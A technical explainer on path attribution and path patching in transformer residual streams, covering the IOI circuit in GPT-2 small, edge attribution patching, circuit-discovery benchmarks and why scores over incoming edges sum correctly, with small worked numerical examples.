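# Linear path attribution in transformer residual streams and where it fails

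## Residual streams, paths and patching

Path attribution is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour by its internal parts. It applies to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Path attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if one part had received a different signal from an earlier part. The estimate comes from a gradient, so it treats the model as linear around a single run. An experiment called path patching measures the same change exactly. Both methods rely on the transformer's residual connections.

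### The residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, the embedding. From there the transformer carries one running vector per token position through all its layers. This running vector is the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer, or block, changes it twice, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two changes as two additions. With r for the stream on entering the block:

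r′ = r + Attn(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

The attention layer moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) then processes each position separately. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final stream vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Neither step overwrites anything. A later component can cancel an earlier one by writing its negative, but both terms stay in the sum. So at any depth the stream is the embedding e plus the outputs of all the components so far:

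r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Each attention head counts as a separate component here. Textbooks describe an attention layer as joining its heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products to the stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Ignoring bias terms, its final stream vector is a sum of 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

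Layer normalisation complicates this, but we leave it for later. It rescales the stream before each component reads it, and the rescaling depends on the whole sum.

An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the position where it will write, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. The dot products of the query with the keys, after a softmax, give the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one and determine how much the head takes from each position. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the values by its output matrix and adds the result to the stream. An earlier component can therefore influence the head through its query, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these three routes Q-, K- and V-composition. A change in the values passes through the head linearly as long as the attention pattern is fixed, while a change in the query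 or keys passes through the softmax, which is nonlinear.

### Components, edges and paths

Because every component's input is a sum with one term per earlier component, it makes sense to draw the model as a graph in which each component has a direct edge to every later one, even ten layers on. As Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the software keeps a running total rather than computing each edge separately. The edges represent the individual terms in that total. They also have a counterpart in the parameters. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights", which describe how much of what the first layer writes the second reads.

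A path is a chain of one or more edges. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, use a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each adding its output to the stream:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

Four paths lead from the input x to the output. One skips both layers, one passes through f₀ alone, one through f₁ alone, and one through f₀ and then f₁. If f₁ is linear, its output is the sum of a contribution from each of the last two paths. A nonlinear f₁ generally doesn't allow this split, which causes much of the trouble with path attribution.

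The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 attention heads or none, and then through the MLP or not. That gives 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths from the embedding to the logits, counting only whole components. There are far fewer edges, so most practical work scores edges.

Here, "path" always means a route through the network. In the literature on integrated gradients, an attribution method discussed later, "path" also means the straight line between two inputs along which the method averages gradients.

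### Clean runs, corrupted runs and activation patching

Researchers measure what a component does by comparing two runs of the model. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The two prompts share nearly everything else, including their grammar and the need for a name as the next word.

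The metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model gives the clean answer the higher logit. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the other name. The correct name came out ahead on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The two percentages probably don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues only compared the two names, while the lower figure seems to come from a stricter test in which the correct name has to beat every other token.

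In activation patching, the experimenter runs both prompts and saves the activations, then runs one prompt again with a single activation overwritten by its value from the other run. The model recomputes everything after that point as usual, and the change in the metric is the effect of the patch. Since the two runs differ in one detail, the patch can only reveal components that respond to that detail, which is mostly what the experimenter wants. Wang and colleagues chose a wider contrast than the pair above. Their corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, so no name repeats and the task no longer applies.

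The patch can go in either direction. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, which roughly tests whether an activation is necessary. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, which roughly tests whether an activation is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with two toy circuits. In the first, a component C fires only if A and B both carry the right signal. Noising A breaks the circuit, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. In the second, C needs only one of the two, so noising A does nothing and denoising A restores the behaviour. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore miss parts of one kind of circuit or the other.

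### Path patching

An ordinary patch reaches every later component that reads the stream, so it measures a total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look identical under such a patch. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly and B also reads A and boosts or dampens the result. Telling them apart means changing what one reader receives and leaving the others alone, and the additive stream makes this easy. For an edge from a start node to an end node, with noising, the procedure is:

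1. Run both prompts. Save the start node's output in each, c(clean) and c(corrupted), and the stream r that the end node reads in the clean run.
2. Subtract the old output and add the new one: r̂ = r − c(clean) + c(corrupted).
3. Run the clean prompt again, giving r̂ to the end node alone. Every other component still receives the start node's clean output.
4. Let the end node's changed output flow on through the rest of the model, and record the change in the metric.

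If the end node is an attention head, the experimenter can restrict step 3 to the head's query, key or value input. If the end node is the unembedding, the result is the start node's direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through any other component. The indirect effect is the part that passes through other components. To patch a longer path, the experimenter patches the first edge, sends the end node's changed output only to the next node in the path, and repeats this for each remaining edge.

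Wang and colleagues introduced the method in a slightly looser form. They fixed all attention heads other than the start node at their clean outputs, but let the MLPs between the start and end nodes recompute. Their "direct" effect of one head on another therefore includes routes through MLPs as well as the edge between the two heads.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths. They copy each node once for every component that uses its output, and repeat this back to the input until every path has its own copy of the prompt. They then feed the clean prompt to the paths that should matter under the hypothesis being tested, and the other prompt to the rest. They tried this on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the last occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the standard account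 of induction explained only 28.2% of these heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding further paths raised the figure to 73.5%. Patching single nodes could not have tested such a specific claim about which inputs the heads use.

### The heads behind IOI

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logit difference, then for heads that change the queries of the heads that increased it, then for heads that change the values of that second group, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups. The label 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

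- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) attend from the last token to the indirect object, "Mary", and copy that name to the output.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) also attend to names but write against them, which lowers the logit difference.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) attend from the last token to the second "John" and alter the name movers' queries, so that these avoid the repeated name.
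- Duplicate token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less sharply, 0.10) attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and, less sharply, 5.8 and 5.9) supply the same signal by attending from the second "John" to the token after the first one.
- Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) write information about "John" at the token after it, where the induction heads' keys pick it up.
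- Backup name mover heads, eight in all, take over the copying when an experimenter knocks out the name movers.

Later work often treats this circuit as ground truth, which calls for some caution. The circuit covers only attention heads, since Wang and colleagues didn't intervene on the MLPs. It keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when every head outside it is set to an average value. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model made their logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

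### The cost of patching every edge

Each patch needs its own forward pass. Patching every component is manageable because the number of passes grows linearly with the number of components, though *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) finds even this prohibitive for the largest models. Patching every edge takes many more passes, because every component connects to every later one, so the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components.

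GPT-2 small has 157 components that write to the stream. They have 32,491 outgoing edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, close to the 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues report. GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads, has eight times as many components and about 2.2 million edges. Giving each token position its own nodes multiplies the count again, and these counts are for only one pair of prompts.

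Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which moves from the output towards the input, testing one edge at a time and discarding those that barely affect the result. For a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, it kept 68 of 32,000 edges, so nearly all the tests were on edges that turned out not to matter. Because ACDC visits each edge at most once, the number of passes it needs grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) state in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They still left exhaustive edge patching out of their GPT-2 small experiments because it required too much compute. The gradient estimate they used instead scores every edge at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass.

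## How a path score is computed

A gradient can estimate the effect of patching an activation without a new run for each patch. The estimate is the change in the activation multiplied element by element by the gradient of the metric at that activation, then summed. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed this method for ordinary activation patching and then extended it to edges. For an edge, the gradient must cover only the change's effect through the edge's end node. The residual stream makes that gradient easy to find.

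### Around the blocks and through them

A residual block adds its output to its input:

r₁ = r₀ + f₁(r₀)

If r₀ changes by a small vector δ, then r₁ changes by approximately (I + J₁)δ. I is the identity matrix, which copies δ unchanged, and J₁ is the Jacobian of f₁, the matrix of its derivatives at the current input. The term J₁δ is the block's response to the change. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He et al., 2016) derived this split for image classifiers to explain why training signals can reach the early layers of a very deep network.

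Two blocks in a row give a product, which expands into four terms:

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

These terms match the four paths of the two-layer network described earlier. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ terms. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes the same paths for the forward pass and calls this the "unraveled view". The derivative splits exactly between these paths, but a nonlinear block's output in the forward pass does not. Each Jacobian depends on the whole stream at its block's input, so the terms hold for one run only.

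Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient travels along single paths. They ran a trained image classifier with 54 blocks forward, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen blocks and around the others. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with k. More than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, yet paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost no gradient. This may not hold for language models, since the classifier had no attention layers. Path attribution uses the same basic procedure of running the whole model forward and then following the gradient back along chosen routes.

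The term I is the direct edge. No nonlinearity acts on δ there, so a block ten layers later receives the change exactly as the start node wrote it. In an ordinary forward pass, the components in between would respond to the change, and the terms containing J describe those responses. The direct edge excludes them by holding the output of every intermediate component at its value from the reference run. The change stays at its own token position because only attention heads move information between positions.

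Kaiming He and colleagues give two conditions for a clean identity term. The skip connection must copy its input without scaling or gating it, and nothing may act on the stream after the addition. If every skip connection multiplied the stream by a factor λ, n blocks would multiply a change by λⁿ, which soon becomes tiny or enormous as n grows. They tried a factor of 0.5 in a 110-layer classifier. One version didn't converge well, and another, which also halved the blocks' outputs, had a test error of 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unscaled network. GPT-2 meets both conditions between its blocks because it applies layer normalisation to each component's input, leaving the stream unchanged.

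### The end-node gradient

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream at every layer. For an edge this is too broad, because it counts every later component that reads the stream as well as the direct route to the logits. Nanda suggests picturing a copy. Just before the end node v, clone the stream, give the clone to v alone, and let everything else use the original. The gradient of the metric with respect to the clone is the end-node gradient, g_v. If u is the start node's output, the score is

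path score (u → v) = (u_clean − u_corrupted) · g_v

Both vectors have as many dimensions as the stream, 768 in GPT-2 small, and their dot product is a single number in the units of the metric. Here the score estimates the effect of a denoising patch, so g_v comes from the corrupted run. A positive score means the clean signal on this edge pushes the logit difference towards the clean answer. For noising, g_v comes from the clean run and the subtraction is reversed. The two versions can disagree because the gradients differ between the runs.

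The change in u is the exact difference between two runs. All the approximation is in g_v, which replaces the end node and everything after it with their slopes at the reference run.

All edges into the same input share one gradient, because that input is a sum and the derivative with respect to one term of a sum equals the derivative with respect to the whole. Syed and colleagues use this identity to show that a single backward pass is enough for all edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges but only 445 end-node inputs: three for each of its 144 heads, one for each of its 12 MLPs and one for the unembedding.

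The software doesn't even need to clone the stream. On its way back, backpropagation already computes the gradient with respect to each head's query, key and value vectors. Let x be any one of these at one position. Apart from layer normalisation, whose scale factor Nanda treats as a constant, x is a linear function of the stream, so the chain rule takes its gradient back to the stream in one multiplication:

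x = r Wₓ + bₓ

gₓ = (∂Y/∂x) Wₓᵀ

Here Y is the metric, r and x are row vectors, and Wₓ is the head's query, key or value matrix. In GPT-2 small this matrix maps 768 dimensions to 64, so gₓ can only point in directions that the head reads. If the start node changes the stream only in directions the head doesn't read, the edge scores zero. The head has one query gradient, at the position where it writes, and separate key and value gradients at every position it can attend to. The edge's total score is the sum of the scores at all positions.

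An MLP works the same way, using the gradient at the inputs of its hidden neurons and the matrix that produces those inputs. The unembedding doesn't need this step because, normalisation aside, the logit difference is linear in the final stream. The end-node gradient is therefore the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". The path score is then the start node's direct effect, which Nanda identifies with an older technique, direct logit attribution.

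What g_v covers after the end node matters for reading the scores. The end node writes to the stream, later components read what it wrote, and g_v includes all of those routes. A path score therefore describes one direct hop followed by every later route together. Suppose the edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query scores highly. The score doesn't show whether the name mover then acts on the logits directly or by way of another head. To score a specific longer path u → v → w, one first carries the change through v and then applies the gradient of the next reader:

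path score (u → v → w) = J_v(u_clean − u_corrupted) · g_w

This picks out one of the routes that g_v adds together.

### A worked example

Take a network in which every quantity is a single number. The embedding e feeds a component A, both feed a component B, and the metric Y is the sum of all three:

A = 3e

B = 0.5(e + A)

Y = e + A + B

In the corrupted run, e is 1, so A is 3, B is 2 and Y is 6. In the clean run, e is 2, so A is 6, B is 4 and Y is 12.

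To score the edges into B, we give B its own copy of e + A. The copy affects Y only through B, which multiplies it by 0.5, so the end-node gradient at B is 0.5. The embedding changes by 1 and A changes by 3. The table gives the scores for these two edges and the other four.

| Edge | Change in start node | End-node gradient | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e → B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A → B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
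| e → A | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| e → Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A → Y | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B → Y | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Path patching gives exactly the same answer for e → B because the network is linear. When B receives the clean embedding and A's corrupted output, its input is 2 + 3 = 5 and it returns 2.5. The rest of the network stays corrupted, so Y is 1 + 3 + 2.5 = 6.5, which is 0.5 above its corrupted value.

The ordinary gradient at the same point would give the wrong scores for the edges into B. Changing e + A by one unit for all readers changes Y by 1.5, of which 0.5 comes through B and 1 comes directly from e + A. Using 1.5 instead of 0.5 would triple both scores.

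The edge e → A has a gradient of 4.5 because A multiplies its input by 3, and each unit of A contributes 1 directly and 0.5 through B. Its score therefore includes the 1.5 that the table lists for A → B, so adding the scores of consecutive edges counts the same effect twice. Scores of edges into the same node can be added, as with the 0.5 and 1.5 that make up B's full contribution of 2.

The block expansion gives the same total. A has Jacobian 3 and B has Jacobian 0.5, so when e rises by 1, Y changes by (1 + 0.5)(1 + 3) = 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 6.

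### What it costs

The two forward passes and one backward pass together take about as much computation as four forward passes. Nanda compares this with exact patching of each head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, which needs 120,000 forward passes. The gradient estimate is therefore about 30,000 times faster.

Edges are scored by multiplying a matrix of start-node changes by a matrix of end-node gradients. The product contains every path score at a given token position, and each score takes only one dot product. In GPT-2 small, computing the product takes about 54 million multiplications per position, less than half as many as a forward pass. In GPT-2 XL, it takes about 7 billion, nearly as many as five forward passes, but exact patching would take 2.2 million passes.

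### First results on the IOI circuit

Nanda expected the estimate to work better on edges than on whole activations, because a linear approximation is most accurate for small changes and a patch on one edge changes only one component's contribution to one reader's input. He tried it on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, scoring every pair of heads and splitting each receiving head into its query, key and value inputs. His clean and corrupted prompts differed only in the second mention of a name.

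The resulting heatmap was sparse, with nearly all pairs close to zero. The largest positive and negative scores recovered, in his words, "(some) key edges" of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. He gave no count, and he found the overall picture messy, because heads differ a lot in total importance and each head's total is spread over all its incoming edges. The clearer findings came from looking at heads he already knew to matter:

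- S-inhibition head 8.6 received strong input to its values from the two induction heads and from duplicate token head 3.0, and it affected several name movers through their queries. Both agree with the published circuit.
- Name mover 9.9 received input to its queries from the S-inhibition heads, as expected. It also affected the queries of later heads, notably the negative name movers. Nanda hadn't expected this and took it as a hint about how backup behaviour works.
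- Induction head 5.5 mostly affected the S-inhibition heads, but it showed no incoming edges at all. In the published circuit, previous token heads feed the keys of the induction heads.

The edge is missing because Nanda's two prompts are still identical near the first mention of the name, where the previous token heads produce the relevant output. A head in GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so its output there is the same in both runs, u_clean − u_corrupted is zero, and the score is zero whatever the gradient. Exact path patching on these prompts would miss the edge too, so the linear approximation isn't the cause. Wang and colleagues could find the edge because their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names.

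This was a first exploration of a single task, and Nanda wrote that he had explored the results less than he would have liked. He compared the edges with the published diagram by eye. The surprising edge from 9.9 to the negative name movers is still only a hypothesis on this evidence. He recommended using the technique to generate hypotheses and suggested checking the highest-scoring candidates with real patches. A false positive then adds one extra check, while a false negative may go unnoticed.

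### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues used the path score to automate the search for circuits, in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). They score every edge in the noising direction, average the absolute scores over a set of prompt pairs, and keep the k highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compares EAP with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. IOI and Greater-Than, the year-completion task, use GPT-2 small. Docstring uses a four-layer model without MLPs, which completes the documentation of a Python function. The comparison uses ROC curves, which plot the share of true circuit edges a method keeps against the share of other edges it keeps by mistake, for every possible cutoff. A larger area under the curve means the method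 separates the two kinds of edges better. EAP had the largest area on IOI and Greater-Than. On Docstring, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, a measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the clean ones.

EAP can't use that metric in the same way. With nothing patched, the KL divergence from the clean predictions is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and so is every path score. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

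The scores separated the known IOI circuit quite well from the rest of the model. The scores of edges in the circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, against 0.008 for all other edges, a ratio of about 17. The ratio was about 12 on Greater-Than and just under 4 on Docstring, the task where ACDC performed better. The signs also made sense, since corrupting name movers lowers the logit difference. On IOI, edges from name movers averaged −0.09 and edges from negative name movers averaged +0.31.

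EAP did much worse at approximating exact patching. Syed and colleagues compared the two on Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, and found an R² of only 0.27. The line of best fit for the exact effects against the estimates had a slope of 0.531. This low slope mostly reflects how loosely the estimates and exact effects agree. It probably doesn't mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, which is how Syed and colleagues interpreted it. Some edges do get badly inflated scores, but an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and a slope of 0.531 with that correlation implies that the two sets of scores have almost the same spread.

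EAP can find circuits with such a rough estimate probably in part because it uses the scores only to rank edges, and nearly all edges in these models matter so little that a rough score is enough to discard them. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy test. They recommended combining the methods. On Docstring, running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it kept gave better results than EAP alone.

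### How EAP ranks in later comparisons

Newer benchmarks mostly test whether a circuit behaves like the model it came from, not whether it matches a human's diagram. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) runs this test on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, using IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions (MCQA) and school science questions (ARC). It replaces every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run and computes a faithfulness score, which is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every edge replaced and 1 if it matches the full model's logit difference. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and faithfulness is plotted against size. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD),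 where lower is better.

EAP-IG-inputs, a variant that averages gradients over several points between the two prompts, did best on average on both measures. Mueller and colleagues describe plain EAP as competitive. A few of their CMD results show how the methods compare:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
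| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Across all eleven combinations of model and task, mean CMD is 0.075 for EAP and 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs. The difference comes entirely from IOI in Qwen-2.5, where plain gradients do considerably worse on this measure. They lose little on most other tasks, and EAP would be slightly ahead without that result.

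Exact edge patching measures the effects that EAP estimates, yet it did far worse in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was run on fewer examples, since it is so slow. They also point out that both methods test each edge by itself, while a circuit requires removing thousands at once. Accurate scores for single edges therefore don't guarantee a good circuit.

The score also depends on which activations are used to compute the change in u. When Mueller and colleagues computed EAP scores with average activations instead of those from the corrupted prompt, the CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Part of that increase occurs because the test also uses activations from the corrupted prompt.

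The method used to select edges from their scores also affects the resulting circuit. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a competition entry, improved on MIB's greedy selection for almost all models and tasks. For CMD, it used integer programming and prioritized edges with positive scores. For CPR, it used resampling to keep only edges whose scores were consistently positive.

The 2026 literature mostly treats EAP as a strong baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats MIB's ranking. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) counts EAP among the two best attribution methods on MIB and builds on it to test a different gradient rule. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, lists EAP and two of its variants as stable algorithms but warns that they rely on a local linear approximation.

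Newer methods now rank near the top of the benchmark, but their leads can be hard to interpret. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method with Matryoshka Attribution, from the same year, and finds that most of Matryoshka Attribution's CPR lead on MIB comes from overshoot, meaning circuits with a faithfulness above 1. A circuit can overshoot by leaving out components that lower the right answer's score, such as the negative name movers in IOI. Overshoot improves a method's CPR score but worsens its CMD score.

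## Why path scores add up over start nodes

Nanda notes that the path scores of all the edges into one end node, including the edge from the embedding, should add up to that node's total score. This total is easy to compute directly.

The proof takes one line. Let x_v be the residual stream that the end node v reads, and let Δ mean the clean value minus the corrupted one. The stream is the sum of everything written to it before v, so Δx_v is the sum of the writers' changes. All edges into v share the gradient g_v, which therefore comes out of the sum:

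Σᵤ (Δu · g_v) = (Σᵤ Δu) · g_v = Δx_v · g_v

In the example network from the previous section, e rises from 1 to 2, with A = 3e, B = 0.5(e + A) and Y = e + A + B. The edges into B from e and A have scores of 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2. B's input rises from 4 to 8 and its end-node gradient is 0.5, so the right-hand side is also 4 × 0.5 = 2.

Computing the total takes one dot product per end node, while scoring the edges separately takes one per edge. In Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized open model, Kramár and colleagues found that the separate dot products took more computation than all the changes and gradients that go into them.

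### What the sum must include

The identity needs a complete list of start nodes. In GPT-2 these are:

- the token embedding and the position embedding, a vector that tells the model where in the text a token stands
- every attention head and MLP in earlier layers
- the heads in v's own layer, if v is an MLP

A head's key and value inputs need this list at every position the head can attend to. The input x_v is the residual stream before layer normalisation, so the normalisation counts as part of v.

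Some of these terms are usually zero. If the two prompts line up token by token, each position embedding is the same in both runs and cancels. Fixed biases always cancel, because a component adds the same bias vector in every run. Biases do matter in methods that attribute whole activations instead of differences between runs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which replaces MLP layers with sparser and more readable substitutes, treats constant bias vectors as start nodes alongside the token embeddings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives each bias its own "stub path".

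Leaving out the embedding makes the total wrong by exactly Δe · g_v. In the example, the sum drops from 2 to 1.5 for B and from 4.5 to zero for A, which reads nothing else. In IOI, the effect depends on the position. If the prompts differ only in the second "John", the token embedding changes only at that position, so omitting it doesn't change the total for a name mover's query at the last token.

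Leaving out MLPs has the same kind of effect. Nanda's heatmap covered only pairs of heads, so the scores into a head shouldn't be expected to add up to that head's total. The first MLP may be an especially large omission. As far as Nanda can tell, it works as an extended embedding in GPT-2 small, and later layers read its output instead of the token embedding.

The scores must also keep their signs. Two edges with scores of 3 and −2 have a total of 1, but their absolute scores add up to 5. EAP uses absolute scores to rank edges, which is fine. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a further step, in which researchers score a component by summing the absolute scores of all its edges. This sum can be large even when the component's inputs almost completely cancel.

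Information flow routes (IFR), another way of scoring edges, instead rescales the scores into every node so that they add up to 1. This guarantees that the sum is correct, but it gives the edges into an unimportant node the same total score as the edges into an important one. Mueller and colleagues therefore couldn't build an IFR circuit by picking the highest-scoring edges, and had to use a greedy search.

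### Why a correct sum is no evidence of accuracy

The proof doesn't require g_v to be a gradient. If we replaced it with a random vector, the scores would still add up to that vector's dot product with Δx_v. The identity therefore holds however nonlinear the model is, and however badly the scores estimate the real effects. Checking the identity can reveal bugs such as a missing component or misaligned positions, but not a gradient taken from the wrong run.

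*READ* (2026) gives an example of scores that add up but are still misleading. In a video classifier, the obvious score for each contribution is its dot product with the classifier's weights for the chosen class, and these scores sum exactly to the logit. But the classifier first normalises the stream, which removes its length, so a contribution that only makes the stream longer gets a score even though it has no effect on the logit. The part of the weight vector that produces these misleading scores is 32–44% of the whole.

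Sums of direct effects have a different weakness, which is that they can overstate the importance of later layers relative to earlier ones. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) scores a language model's components by their direct effects alone, which gave the later half of the layers about twice as much credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, while removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29%.

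A stronger property, called completeness, requires the scores to add up to the actual change in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) shows that averaging gradients along a line between two inputs guarantees completeness. A gradient at a single point guarantees it only for linear functions.

Even averaging can lose completeness when researchers apply it to internal components. EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradient over several steps and then multiplies it by the component's total change. As *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out, this is a good approximation only if the component changes by about the same amount at each step. An older method called conductance avoids the problem by multiplying each step's gradient by the component's change at that step. The sum identity still holds for EAP-IG-inputs because all edges into a node share the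 averaged gradient, so satisfying the identity doesn't guarantee completeness.

To test a total, an experimenter can give v its whole clean input in a corrupted run and compare the effect with the sum of the scores. This takes one extra forward pass per end node. A match doesn't validate the individual edge scores, because an overestimate on one edge can cancel an underestimate on another.

### Scores at a node's input and at its output

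The sum of the incoming path scores matches the end node's score measured at its input. Attribution patching usually scores a component at its output, using the actual change in what it writes. With h_v for the gradient of the metric at v's output and J_v for v's Jacobian, the two scores are:

input side: Δx_v · g_v = (J_v Δx_v) · h_v

output side: Δv · h_v

The input-side score uses the change predicted by a linear approximation of v, while the output-side score uses the actual change. The two scores agree if v is linear and generally differ otherwise.

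A ReLU neuron whose input is −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run has outputs of 0 and 3. If each unit of output adds 1 to the metric, the neuron's output-side score is 3. With the gradient from the corrupted run, where the neuron's slope is 0, the input-side score is 0 and so is the score of every incoming edge. With the gradient from the clean run, where the slope is 1, the input-side score is 4. The sum identity holds in both cases. A researcher who compares incoming edge scores with an output-side score will therefore often find a gap even when the code is correct.

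For gated MLPs, the kind used in Llama and Qwen models, the gap can be a factor of two when a method attributes whole activations and holds the gate's nonlinearity fixed. These MLPs multiply two quantities that both come from the stream. If the quantities are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for the first and 3 × 2 for the second, a total of 12. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows that halving the gradient through such a product, the "half rule", restores the right total. Without it, a path through three gated MLPs would get eight times its proper score.

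Other methods force the two sides to match. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) starts with credit at the output and divides each component's share among the earlier components in proportion to their contributions, until all of it reaches the embeddings. These proportions become unstable when contributions cancel. If two inputs of 100 and −99 produce a total of 1, one unit of credit becomes 100 units for the first and −99 for the second. The method keeps the denominator from getting too small, so it conserves credit only approximately. Path scores don't need this division, but they don't pass on the end node's output-side score.

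### Routes from the embedding to the output

The same sum works for whole routes. A route's score is the change in the embedding multiplied by the slope of every step along the way. The change in e is 1, so in the example each score is just the product of the slopes:

| Route | Slopes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| e → Y | 1 | 1 |
| e → A → Y | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| e → B → Y | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| e → A → B → Y | 3 × 0.5 × 1 | 1.5 |

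Because this network is linear, the scores add up to 6, the true change in Y. In a real transformer, the scores add up to Δe multiplied by the gradient at the embedding, which is only an estimate of the change.

A nonlinear model's gradient splits between routes in this way, but its output doesn't, and the two are easy to confuse. *The residual expansion*, a LessWrong post, split the output of transformers with MLPs into a sum over routes. Its author withdrew the mathematics after another user, Joseph Miller, pointed out the error.

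### Adding up routes without listing them

GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ routes from the embedding to the logits, so nobody can score them one at a time. Backpropagation adds them all up by working backwards and reusing what it has already computed. In the example:

1. The total slope from B to Y is 1.
2. The total slope from A to Y is 1 directly plus 0.5 × 1 through B, which is 1.5.
3. The total slope from e to Y is 1 directly, plus 0.5 × 1 through B, plus 3 × 1.5 through A, which is 6.

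The third step covers both routes through A with one multiplication. In general, the gradient is the product of the slopes along each route, summed over all routes. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) states this rule and traces it to work by Bauer in 1974. Backpropagation visits each edge once, so its running time depends on the number of edges, not the number of routes.

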